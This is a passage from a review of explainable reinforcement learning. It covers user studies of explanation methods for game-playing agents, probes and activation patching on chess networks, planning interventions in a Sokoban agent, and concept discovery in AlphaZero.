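with any result below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Suppose a broken agent scores 20 and a sound one 100. If a coding agent with reward decomposition repairs the broken agent to 76 points, the repair score is 0.7.

In the control runs, the coding agent has the source code, the broken agent and the game, but no explanation. If it reaches 60 points, its score is 0.5, and reward decomposition accounts for only the other 0.2. If a misleading saliency map leads it to a repair worth only 44 points, the score is 0.3, which is worse than with no explanation.

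In another set of runs, the coding agent receives a plain description of the fault. If it still can't fully repair the game-playing agent, the remaining difficulty is engineering, not diagnosis. The researchers plan at least six runs for each combination of fault and method because reinforcement learning results vary widely between runs.

They expect at least one explanation method to make repairs worse for at least one fault. This could happen if the explanation correctly describes a symptom that isn't the cause, and the coding agent works on the symptom instead. As a warning, they cite ALMANACS, an earlier benchmark for explanations of language models, in which no method did better than giving no explanation.

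The proposed faults include a reward setting that makes large and small treasures worth the same and a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. Some may be too easy to find without an explanation. A coding agent that can read the training code might notice a wrong discount factor immediately, and it has probably read about many standard bugs during its own training. If it repairs nearly everything unaided, explanations can improve its results very little. Rachum and colleagues plan to check for this by asking the coding agent to identify faults from a description alone. They also plan to add unfamiliar combinations of faults. Two of their proposed cases involve no bug in the code. In one, an agent that learned to cool a data centre in summer has to run it in winter.

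A good score might not apply to human developers, who read pictures and text differently from a language model. To check this, the researchers suggest interviewing about 12 experienced programmers and comparing their judgements with the coding agent's. The paper reports no results and leaves the first trial run to a follow-up.

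## Experiments in which people infer an agent's goal or next move

An agent with no planted fault can still be hard to understand, and one that has learned the wrong goal may play competently. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations help people tell what an agent is playing for. They trained four agents on Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

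- **Eat dots:** one point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** one point for each energy pill, which makes the ghosts edible for a while, and one for each ghost eaten.
- **Survive:** half a point for every step alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

Participants saw a frame of the game with an explanation of one agent's decision in that position, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. The 100 participants, recruited online, answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

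The first kind was a video of what the agent did next in a similar position, which a program found by searching recordings of the agent's past play. The second was a chart and written summary of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), a longer account of the same study, describes how the language model GPT-4o wrote these summaries. The third was a sentence naming the agent's next action. The fourth was a SARFA saliency map, which highlights what affects the chosen move in particular.

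| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident or very confident answers (of 400) | Correct among those | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar past play | 53.0% | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Summary of expected rewards | 34.9% | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time on average, and usually between 21 and 29 per cent of the time over 400 answers. The results for the action sentences and the saliency maps are therefore no better than guessing.

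The two explanations that did best both concern the future, and Towers had developed both. It isn't clear that information about the future made the difference, because the explanations also differed in form. The video was the only one that showed movement, and one participant complained that the heat maps were much harder to read without it. The video also shows how the agent behaves, not how its network works. The method uses the network only to find a similar position. No group watched ordinary clips of play, so the study doesn't show whether choosing a similar position helped.

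### How people mistook one goal for another

The action sentences often didn't contain enough information to identify the goal, because agents with different goals chose the same action in nine of the 20 frames. If both the dot-eater and the survivor would move right, a person who reads "move right" can't tell which of the two is playing.

In principle, the reward summaries contained enough information to tell the agents apart. The dot-eater earns a point every two or three steps, the agent that eats pills and ghosts earns one every 20 to 30 steps, and the survivor earns half a point at every step. Only the agent that loses a life expects negative rewards. Participants identified that agent about half the time, but were right only about 30 per cent of the time for the other three. Someone who saw positive rewards, ruled out losing a life and then guessed would be right 33 per cent of the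 time. So there is no sign that participants used the timing of the rewards.

With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents, though for the dot-eater it led the right answer by only 30 to 27, which could easily be chance. The largest error was for the agent trained to lose a life. Participants said it was eating dots in 37 answers out of about 100, and only 16 answers were right. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people think matter for a goal differ from those the network relies on, so people consistently read the maps as signs of a different goal. A simpler problem is that the maps don't show whether the agent is avoiding a bright ghost or running into it.

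Some goals were hard to tell apart even from the videos. People recognised the agent that ate pills and ghosts 69 per cent of the time, but they mistook the dot-eater for that agent slightly more often than they identified it correctly. An agent heading for an energy pill eats dots on the way, so short clips of the two agents can look alike.

People may also be reluctant to believe that an agent is playing to lose. When participants saw only the next action, they chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although each answer was correct equally often. They identified the survivor 46 per cent of the time, but this overstates how well they recognised it, because they also chose "survive" for the dot-eater in 41 per cent of answers. A developer with the same bias would probably miss an agent whose reward was badly wrong.

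### Confidence in wrong answers

Summed across the table, participants were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and about 38 per cent of those 859 were right. With the action sentences, only 21 per cent of the 48 very confident answers were right. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the videos, where 31 per cent of unconfident answers and 60 per cent of very confident ones were right.

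Participants also rated how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal, but these ratings did not match their accuracy. They rated the action sentences almost as highly as the videos, despite a gap of 24 percentage points in accuracy. They gave the reward summaries the lowest rating, although these came second in accuracy.

Across individuals, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was just 0.159. That figure probably understates the true relationship, because 16 questions give only a rough measure of a person's skill at the task. The comparison between kinds of explanation is more reliable because it uses 400 answers for each kind.

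Careless answering may explain some of the overconfidence. The survey had no attention checks after its opening comprehension questions, and the average time per question fell from over 30 seconds to about 15. The participants were also not developers. The 39 with some AI experience did no better than the rest (33 per cent against 36), but "some experience" may mean very little.

### Reward bars and heat maps in a strategy game

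In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people for two-hour laboratory sessions, which gave them more chance to learn how an agent works than 14 minutes online would. None of the participants studied computer science or had taken an AI course. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank. At each turn, it must attack something in one of the four quarters of the map. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies suffer damage.

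The agent uses reward decomposition, like Septon and colleagues' Pac-Man agent. Its predicted reward $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in position $s$ is the sum of a separate prediction $Q_c(s,a)$ for each reward type $c$:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Six reward types covered damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. A separate neural network predicted each type.

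Suppose the agent can attack either a small, nearly destroyed enemy fort or a large, healthy one. This example uses invented numbers and omits two reward types that contribute nothing.

| Reward type | Attack the small fort | Attack the large fort |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy forts damaged | 20 | 70 |
| Enemy forts destroyed | 100 | 40 |
| Friendly forts damaged | −15 | −15 |
| Towns or cities damaged | −60 | −20 |
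| Total | 45 | 75 |

The agent attacks the large fort, which has the higher total expected reward. Expected damage to cities accounts for this, because the enemy-related parts of the reward add up to 120 for the small fort and 110 for the large one. The totals alone might suggest that the agent expects more from fighting the large fort. Reward bars show the parts side by side for each action.

Each part learns from its own share of the reward. In the first position that participants saw, the agent's attack earned 121 points, 21 for damaging an enemy and 100 for destroying it. The basic learning rule, with the discount factor of 0.9 and learning rate of 0.1 used in the study, is

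$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + 0.1\,\bigl[R_c + 0.9\,Q_c(s',a') - Q_c(s,a)\bigr]$$

where $R_c$ is the reward of type $c$ just received, $s'$ is the next position and $a'$ is the action the agent takes there. If the damage part predicted 30 before an attack that earned 21, and predicts 20 for the next attack, its target is 21 + 0.9 × 20 = 39. The prediction moves a tenth of the way there, to 30.9.

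Anderson and colleagues showed one group of participants reward bars, a second saliency maps, a third both and a control group neither. The maps showed how much each bar changed when the researchers altered a property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or changing the object's health by 30 per cent.

### Why only the combination clearly beat the control

After 14 of the agent's decisions, participants described in writing how it chose its actions. The researchers scored the descriptions against a list of ideas. Four basic ones, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score, were worth 25 per cent each. Participants also earned small bonuses for finer points and lost small amounts for mistakes.

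Only people who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). One reason may be that the two explanations taught people different things. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, ten had seen saliency maps, though that split could easily be chance.

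The other reason is that each group had only about 30 people, so the study could miss a modest benefit from one explanation but would detect two such benefits together. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, the difference was significant (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence (p = 0.086). The study therefore doesn't show that reward bars are useless without saliency maps.

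The scoring may also have favoured the reward bars. The tutorial described them as the AI's prediction of its future score, so people who saw them had a hint about score maximisation before the experiment began.

The bars did reveal a real fault that nobody had planted. They showed large expected penalties for damaging friendly forts, even when the agent was attacking an enemy and had no reason to attack a friend later. The fault came from the learning rule. During training the agent sometimes attacked at random to explore, and $a'$ in the formula includes those random attacks. Suppose a tenth of its attacks were random, and a quarter of those hit a friend, losing 100 points each time. The average penalty would be 2.5 points per future turn, or about 22 points in total after discounting. The trained agent no longer attacks at random, but its predictions still include this penalty.

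Eight participants pointed out this "paranoia", as Anderson and colleagues call it. All eight had seen reward bars, which is unlikely to be chance, but most of the roughly 60 people who saw the bars missed the paranoia.

### Better descriptions without better predictions

Before each of the 14 decisions, participants also predicted which quarter of the map the agent would attack. They saw the explanation afterwards, so it could help them only with later decisions. Their accuracy varied greatly between positions and didn't improve over the session in any group.

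In four positions, at least 75 per cent of the control group predicted correctly, which left little room for an explanation to help. In two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing.

In three positions, the participants who had seen both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best, even though those who had seen both described the agent best at the end. In one of these positions, a control participant correctly expected the agent to simply attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to weigh the agent's own health, which objects were friends and the enemies' health, and got it wrong. Participants with both explanations also ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

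Describing an agent and predicting its next move are different skills. Someone who knows the agent's values may still fail to combine them correctly in eight minutes.

### Predicting Pac-Man's next turn

An earlier experiment also found little benefit for predicting single moves. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made saliency maps by covering one object at a time with the background colour. If $s_o$ is the position with the object covered, the object's influence on the chosen action is

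$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

A positive number means that the agent predicts more reward with the object on the screen than without it, and a negative number means that it predicts less. If the prediction is 10 with a cherry on the screen and 7 without it, the cherry scores +3. If covering a ghost raises the prediction from 10 to 14, the ghost scores −4. The map's shading shows this difference, so unlike a map of brightness alone, it distinguishes helpful objects from harmful ones.

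Forty people first watched short clips of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether a set of maps came from the same clip. They were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and they improved with practice. This shows that the maps contain recognisable information about the scene, but not that anyone understood why the agent moved.

The same people then watched new clips and predicted the agent's next turn. Half saw ordinary screenshots from the end of the clip and half saw saliency maps. The screenshot group scored 56.5 per cent and the map group 58.0 per cent, not a significant difference. The map group's task was harder in one respect, because the maps left out the walls and made objects hard to identify. Iyer and colleagues didn't test maps and screenshots together.

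Results varied widely between clips. In one, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three-quarters of the screenshot group expected her to go for the cherry, as a person might, but 60 per cent of the map group correctly expected her to go down. In another clip, the screenshots worked better. Among ten clips, a few differences are likely to appear by chance, and no single clip's result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. However, an overall test did find that the better aid depended on the clip. A saliency map is most likely to help where the agent's preferences differ from a person's.

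Researchers still use next-move tests, but some of these tests measure whether people can follow a policy they are given. In *ReShap* (2026), participants receive a position from an Atari game together with a readable policy, and work out by hand which action the policy gives. This doesn't test whether they could predict the agent's move without seeing the policy, or identify the agent's goal.

### Predicting a plan several steps ahead

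Knowing either an agent's goal or its next move isn't enough to infer the other, because there may be several good routes to the same pill, and different goals can share actions, as in Ms. Pac-Man. *BXRL* (2026) proposes directly explaining behaviours, its term for recurring patterns that fall between goals and single moves. It describes the effect on people's understanding as an open question.

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) asked people about plans of this intermediate length. They used MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build barracks and produce soldiers. Their method counts the units of each type throughout many recorded games. For each pair of types, a statistical model estimates how one more unit of the first type would change the number of the second if the other counts stayed the same. The method draws an arrow from the first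 to the second when the estimated effect is clearly above or below zero. A chain of arrows might run from the agent's barracks to its ranged soldiers, and then to fewer enemy heavy soldiers.

These arrows summarise how games tend to unfold. Zhang and colleagues say the arrows don't represent the network's own reasoning. Whether some of them appear also depends on how strict the statistical test is. One pair implied that the agent's heavy and ranged soldiers each reduced the number of the other, which confused one expert until the experimenter explained it as a choice about what to produce. In the graph that covers all the games, both of these arrows disappear under a stricter threshold.

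Eight experienced strategy-game players predicted what would happen a few steps later, for example which units the agent would build in response to an enemy's heavy soldiers. Each answered different questions with and without the causal graph. In the control condition, without the graph, players could look back at earlier positions and see SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. They couldn't look back when they had the graph. All eight answers were right with the graph, compared with four of eight in the control condition.

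Eight answers per condition are too few to establish much. The results are compatible with true success rates from 63 to 100 per cent with the graph and from 16 to 84 per cent without it. If each player gave one answer in each condition, four did better with the graph and none did worse. If the graph made no difference, all four changes would still go in the same direction one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory and say they didn't design the study for a statistical comparison.

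The questions also limit what a larger sample could show. For one question, players had to say which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy soldiers, and the graph's arrows show something close to the answer. A player could read the answer off the graph and learn nothing about the agent that she could use without the graph.

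## Strategies and plans found inside agents

Researchers also look inside agents that play well to find out what strategies the agents have learned. Some interpret pictures of an agent's internal activity by eye. Others predict how changing that activity will affect the agent's play and then test the prediction, which gives much stronger evidence.

### Pictures of strategies

The Space Invaders agent that Greydanus and colleagues trained appeared to aim, but they couldn't tell from watching whether it fired into dense groups of aliens or picked out single targets. They made saliency maps for three 2,000-frame stretches of play. As the agent began to aim, one alien would light up on the map for action scores. When the agent fired, the same alien would light up on the map for the value estimate, presumably because the estimate included the points for hitting it. The maps of half-trained agents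 highlighted the shield in front of the ship instead, and those agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming.

Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the trained agent tracks individual targets. But an alien in the line of fire might light up on both maps even if the agent had only moved under the thickest group and started shooting. As with the tunnel in Breakout, the strategy needs its own test. One test, which Greydanus and colleagues do not report, would be to delete the bright alien just before the shot and leave its neighbours in place. An agent that picks single targets should then hold its fire or switch to another alien, while one that fires into groups should shoot anyway.

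A strategy takes many frames, so *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) mapped 120,000 game positions from recorded play. The agents used DQN, an algorithm that trains a network to predict the total reward for each action. For each position, the researchers recorded the 512 numbers in the network's last hidden layer. A technique called t-SNE then placed the positions as dots on a flat map, usually with similar sets of numbers close together. The researchers coloured the dots by features such as the value estimate or the number of lives left, and clicked on them to see the game screens. When a cluster had a clear entrance and exit, they treated it as a sub-strategy and tried to work out when the agent started and stopped it.

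Zahavy and colleagues say that this grouping of positions explains why DQN succeeds, but a map of a successful network can't establish that, because an unsuccessful network might group positions in the same way. Successive frames of a game look almost identical, so dots may be close together because the screens are alike and not because the agent is following a routine. The most informative cases would be screens that look alike but need different actions. In Seaquest, for example, a few pixels show whether the player's submarine has picked up a diver. Surfacing with a diver on board refills the air supply, but without one the player loses a life. If the map puts these two situations far apart, the network has learned more than how the screen looks.

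They also built an automatic version, which groups positions and treats each transition from one group to another as a skill. The grouping rule uses the frames just before and after each position, so it tends to produce groups that last for some time. It is therefore not surprising that the groups look like continuous routines.

### Reading human concepts with a probe

People have to guess what the clusters on a map mean. With a probe, researchers first choose a concept and then check whether they can read it from the network's activity. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used probes on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Any human concepts in its network must therefore have come from self-play.

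To train a linear probe, researchers take a large set of positions and record the activity of one layer for each, a list of numbers $a_i$. They also need the correct value of the concept in each position, $c_i$. Older chess engines contain hand-written formulas for concepts such as king safety and mobility, so a computer can calculate these values automatically. The researchers then look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that predict the concept from the activity. A typical sparse probe minimises

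$$\sum_i \left(c_i - w^\top a_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The probe is trained to minimize its prediction error plus a penalty on the total size of its weights. The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe relies on only a few of the layer's numbers. The chess network itself doesn't change during training. The researchers then test the probe on positions it has not seen.

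A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 80 per cent of positions contain a concept, a probe that always answers "yes" is right 80 per cent of the time. A probe might also compute a simple concept directly from the pieces on the board, so McGrath and colleagues fitted probes to the raw board too. For many concepts, probes were more accurate when fitted to the network's activations than to the board, which suggests that the network had computed something relevant. Those predictions were usually not perfect, so AlphaZero's version of a concept differs somewhat from the human one.

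They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of training. Many concepts appeared at about the same early stage, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results. They also tried to predict the network's value estimate from human concepts. Early in training, the best predictor was material, the total worth of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important only later.

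Researchers may be able to read a concept from a layer even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose a layer contains just two numbers, the material balance $m$ and the number of open files $f$, and the next layer computes $0.5m + 0f$. A probe can read $f$ perfectly, yet doubling $f$ would not affect the network's move. A probe may also be reading something that is only correlated with the concept. If kings are usually safer once the queens are off the board, a probe for king safety could do well by detecting whether the queens are still there. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures correlation, not causation.

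Probes can find only the concepts people think to look for. Researchers have also searched AlphaZero's network for unfamiliar concepts, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes teaching some of them to four grandmasters.

### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different network, which plays at about grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. They tested for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts. In the early layers, their best probes detected a concept with up to about 85 per cent accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50 and 65 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, because half the positions contained the concept and half did not.

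Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's early layers represent chess much as people do and that its deeper layers become increasingly alien. But the early layers are close to the input, and the probed concepts depend on where the pieces are, so a probe may succeed there because the board is still easy to read. They report no probes on the raw board or on an untrained network, which would help to rule this out. The deeper layers might also contain the concepts in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

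The most flexible probe was a small neural network with access to a layer's activity for the whole position. It should have been able to find anything the simpler probes found, but its accuracy on ordinary chess was only 57 to 67 per cent, well below theirs. It probably had too few examples to learn from, so these figures depend on the probe as well as on the chess network.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the concepts on Chess960, which shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start and so makes memorised openings useless. The network plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess. Experts selected and labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. When the researchers trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on these positions, accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent for knight outposts with the best method, and from 77.2 to 72.9 per cent for control of the centre.

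The paper's summary gives the drop as 10 to 20 per cent, but its detailed results show a smaller one. The drop averages 7.6 percentage points across six concepts and three kinds of probe, and the largest is 11.7. Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the network memorises patterns instead of understanding concepts. The probes could equally be at fault, since they may have learned cues that accompany a concept only in ordinary chess. Probes trained on Chess960 alone often did even worse, but they had only about 32 training examples of each concept.

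### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) went beyond probes by altering the activity inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong, freely available chess program. Leela normally searches through possible continuations, but they switched the search off and used only its network, which picks a move in a single pass. They wanted to know whether the network looks ahead to future moves within that pass or relies on rules of thumb about the current position. The network was trained to match the results of searches by an earlier version, which is not strictly learning by trial and error.

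In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. At every layer, the network has a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues predicted that if the network looks ahead, it will store information about the rook's future move in the list for h4, and that damaging this information will make the network less likely to play the knight move.

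To test this, they ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the knight move was no longer good. They then used a technique called activation patching: they ran the network on the puzzle again, but at one layer they replaced the numbers for one square with those from the altered board. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the network's probability for that move.

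Overwriting the square of the future move at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Overwriting whichever of the 61 less relevant squares had the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that seems to carry the information from the future move to the present one. Leela's network has 360 attention heads, components that move information between squares. In one head, they removed only the connection from the square of White's second move to the square of White's first, by setting its strength to zero. In over a tenth of the puzzles, the correct move's log odds then fell by more than 1.5. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

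Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. When White's second move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land, so that the network couldn't take account of what the rook would do there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

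Finally, a probe predicted the destination square of White's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves.

The evidence comes from selected positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In 83 per cent of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as White's first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The study therefore doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game, or whether it compares different lines of play.

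In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to longer sequences and found signs of the player's third and fourth moves, though the fourth was hard to read and seems close to the network's limit. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the sequence ended in checkmate, and other heads played a similar role in other kinds of position.

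Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines of play. Damaging the information about a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it compares the two. But he says he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The network may have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 and a rook move to h4 belong together, and may recognise the whole combination without working through it move by move.

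### Correct solutions that don't reach the output

A network can also find the right move by looking ahead and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this in the same Leela network. They turned the activity at each layer directly into a choice of move, as if the later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the end, using nearly the same criteria that Jenner and colleagues had used for solved puzzles.

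Look-ahead might have failed in these positions, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on them. The pattern was the same, though the effects were somewhat smaller. A probe could still decode the player's next move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. The network's value estimate was also higher for the correct move than for the one it chose in 97 per cent of cases.

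The solution involves a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68 per cent. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favour safe play, meaning moves that protect the king and stop the opponent's threats. They calculated the change in the network's activity that would make it give more weight to the opponent's threats, then shifted the activity in the opposite direction at the second-to-last layer. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

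This shows that a preference for safety can cause the failures, but the push did more than uncover hidden solutions. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it also enabled the network to solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before. The push led to 519 new successes and 129 failures on puzzles that the network had previously solved. It may simply make the network play more boldly, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices and checks.

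The last layer still improves the network's play overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without the last layer was rated 1670. A preference for safe moves probably helps in most games but leads to mistakes in the rare positions that make good puzzles.

Finding a real look-ahead mechanism in an agent isn't enough to predict its move. Someone who read the future moves in a forgotten puzzle would wrongly expect the agent to play the sacrifice.

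### Making a Sokoban agent follow a different plan

Jenner and colleagues' interventions mostly damaged the chess network's choices. A more demanding test is to give an agent a particular new plan and see whether the agent follows it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) runs this test in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push may make the puzzle impossible.

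The agent learned by reinforcement learning and has no separate model of the game's rules. Its three memory layers each hold 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The researchers suspected that these numbers include two predictions about each square: the direction, if any, from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the agent will next push a box off it. They let the agent play 3,000 games, labelled every square according to what the agent later did, and trained linear probes to predict the labels from the 32 numbers.

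The probes did far better than similar ones on the raw grid, but this is a rather easy comparison because one square and its neighbours contain little information about walls and boxes elsewhere. More interestingly, when Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, a route grew from both ends at once, or the agent dropped a blocked route for a longer one. The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, which gave it more time to compute.

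For the main test, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They then changed its memory by simple addition:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

Here $g$ is the list of 32 numbers for one square, and $w_k$ is the list of weights that the probe learned for one prediction. The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. If the agent uses these predictions to plan, it should solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same changes with weights from untrained probes. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent solved the level in the intended way.

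| Route that researchers changed | Memory layer | Trained probe | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's own | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's own | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is the strongest evidence of the studies described here, because Bush and colleagues predicted a specific route and the agent usually took it. The untrained probes also sent the agent the long way surprisingly often, probably because almost any disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. Their results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The researchers also made only 25 levels of each kind by hand, then rotated and mirrored them to get 200.

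Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences and acting on them. The intervention is good evidence that the agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, since it comes mainly from selected examples in which a route changed. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man, but say it is still an open question whether agents in general learn to plan. Sandmann and colleagues cite 2026 work by Taufeeque and colleagues as further evidence of planning in Sokoban.

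### Strategies written as programs

None of these studies produces a strategy that a player could read and follow. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) try to produce one in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* by having a computer write strategies as short programs. Each program is a new player and doesn't come from inside a trained agent.

For chess, a strategy is a logical rule that suggests a move when certain conditions hold. The rule for a fork, for example, suggests a move if the moved piece would then attack two squares. The learning program received 1,297 positions from beginners' games, along with the moves the beginners played, and searched for rules that suggest those moves but not others.

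The researchers tested the rules on 100 further positions, using two main measures. Coverage is the proportion of positions in which a rule applies. Divergence is the average difference between the rule's move and the beginner's, as evaluated by a chess engine. When Stockfish evaluated the moves, the rules imitated beginners better than random moves did, which is a low standard. Divergence also doesn't measure playing strength, because a rule that copied a beginner's mistakes perfectly would get the best possible score.

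Krishnan and colleagues also trained a network to write programs for Karel, a simple language for controlling a robot in a grid. They compared its best programs with those from LEAPS, an earlier method. The highest possible score is 1.1.

| Task | New method | LEAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.1 | 0.74 |
| Find the way through a maze | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Harvest | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Top off | 0.66 | 0.80 |
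| Four corners | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Clean a house | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The new method solved the two simplest navigation tasks but did badly on the house-cleaning and four-corners tasks. It scored higher than LEAPS on four tasks, each time by less than one standard deviation of LEAPS's results. Its clearest advantage is speed, since it tried 28 to 63 programs per task, while LEAPS tried 295 to about 30,000. These counts leave out the 50,000 example programs the network trained on.

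Krishnan and colleagues say that players should be able to understand a strategy of this kind and use it to play measurably better. They have not yet tested whether players can do either.

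## What human players have learned from superhuman agents

A strategy found inside an agent helps a player only if she can learn it and use it without the agent. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether four of the world's best chess players could do this. Earlier work had found many human concepts inside AlphaZero, but Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that human games lack. The other main evidence comes from records of millions of moves in professional Go, though nobody controlled what those players studied.

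### Finding a concept that has no name

Probes need labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of an idea that no person has had. Schut and colleagues instead used the search that AlphaZero runs before each move, which explores possible continuations and records which lines it selected and which it rejected. If an idea helps explain why a line was selected, part of the network's activity should be consistently higher along that line than along a rejected one.

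Let $z_t^+$ be the list of numbers in one layer of the network after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the list after $t$ moves of the rejected line. A concept is a list of weights $v$, or equivalently a direction in the layer's activity, that solves

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

Keeping the total size of the weights, $\lVert v \rVert_1$, small limits the concept to a few of the layer's numbers, as in a sparse probe. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy all the conditions as written, so a working version must also require some minimum difference.

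Suppose a layer has only three numbers. Subtracting the rejected line's numbers from the preferred line's gives (3, 0, −1) after one move and (2, −1, 1) after two. If the minimum difference is 1, the smallest solution is $v = (0.5, 0, 0)$, because only the first number is higher both times. The main layer that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 numbers, so many directions could separate two lines by chance. To reduce this risk, they compared each preferred line with several rejected ones that branch off at different moves. For lines that are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

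Chess players cannot interpret the weights, so the researchers taught each concept through example positions. A new position counts as an example if the same weights also separate AlphaZero's preferred line in that position from a rejected one.

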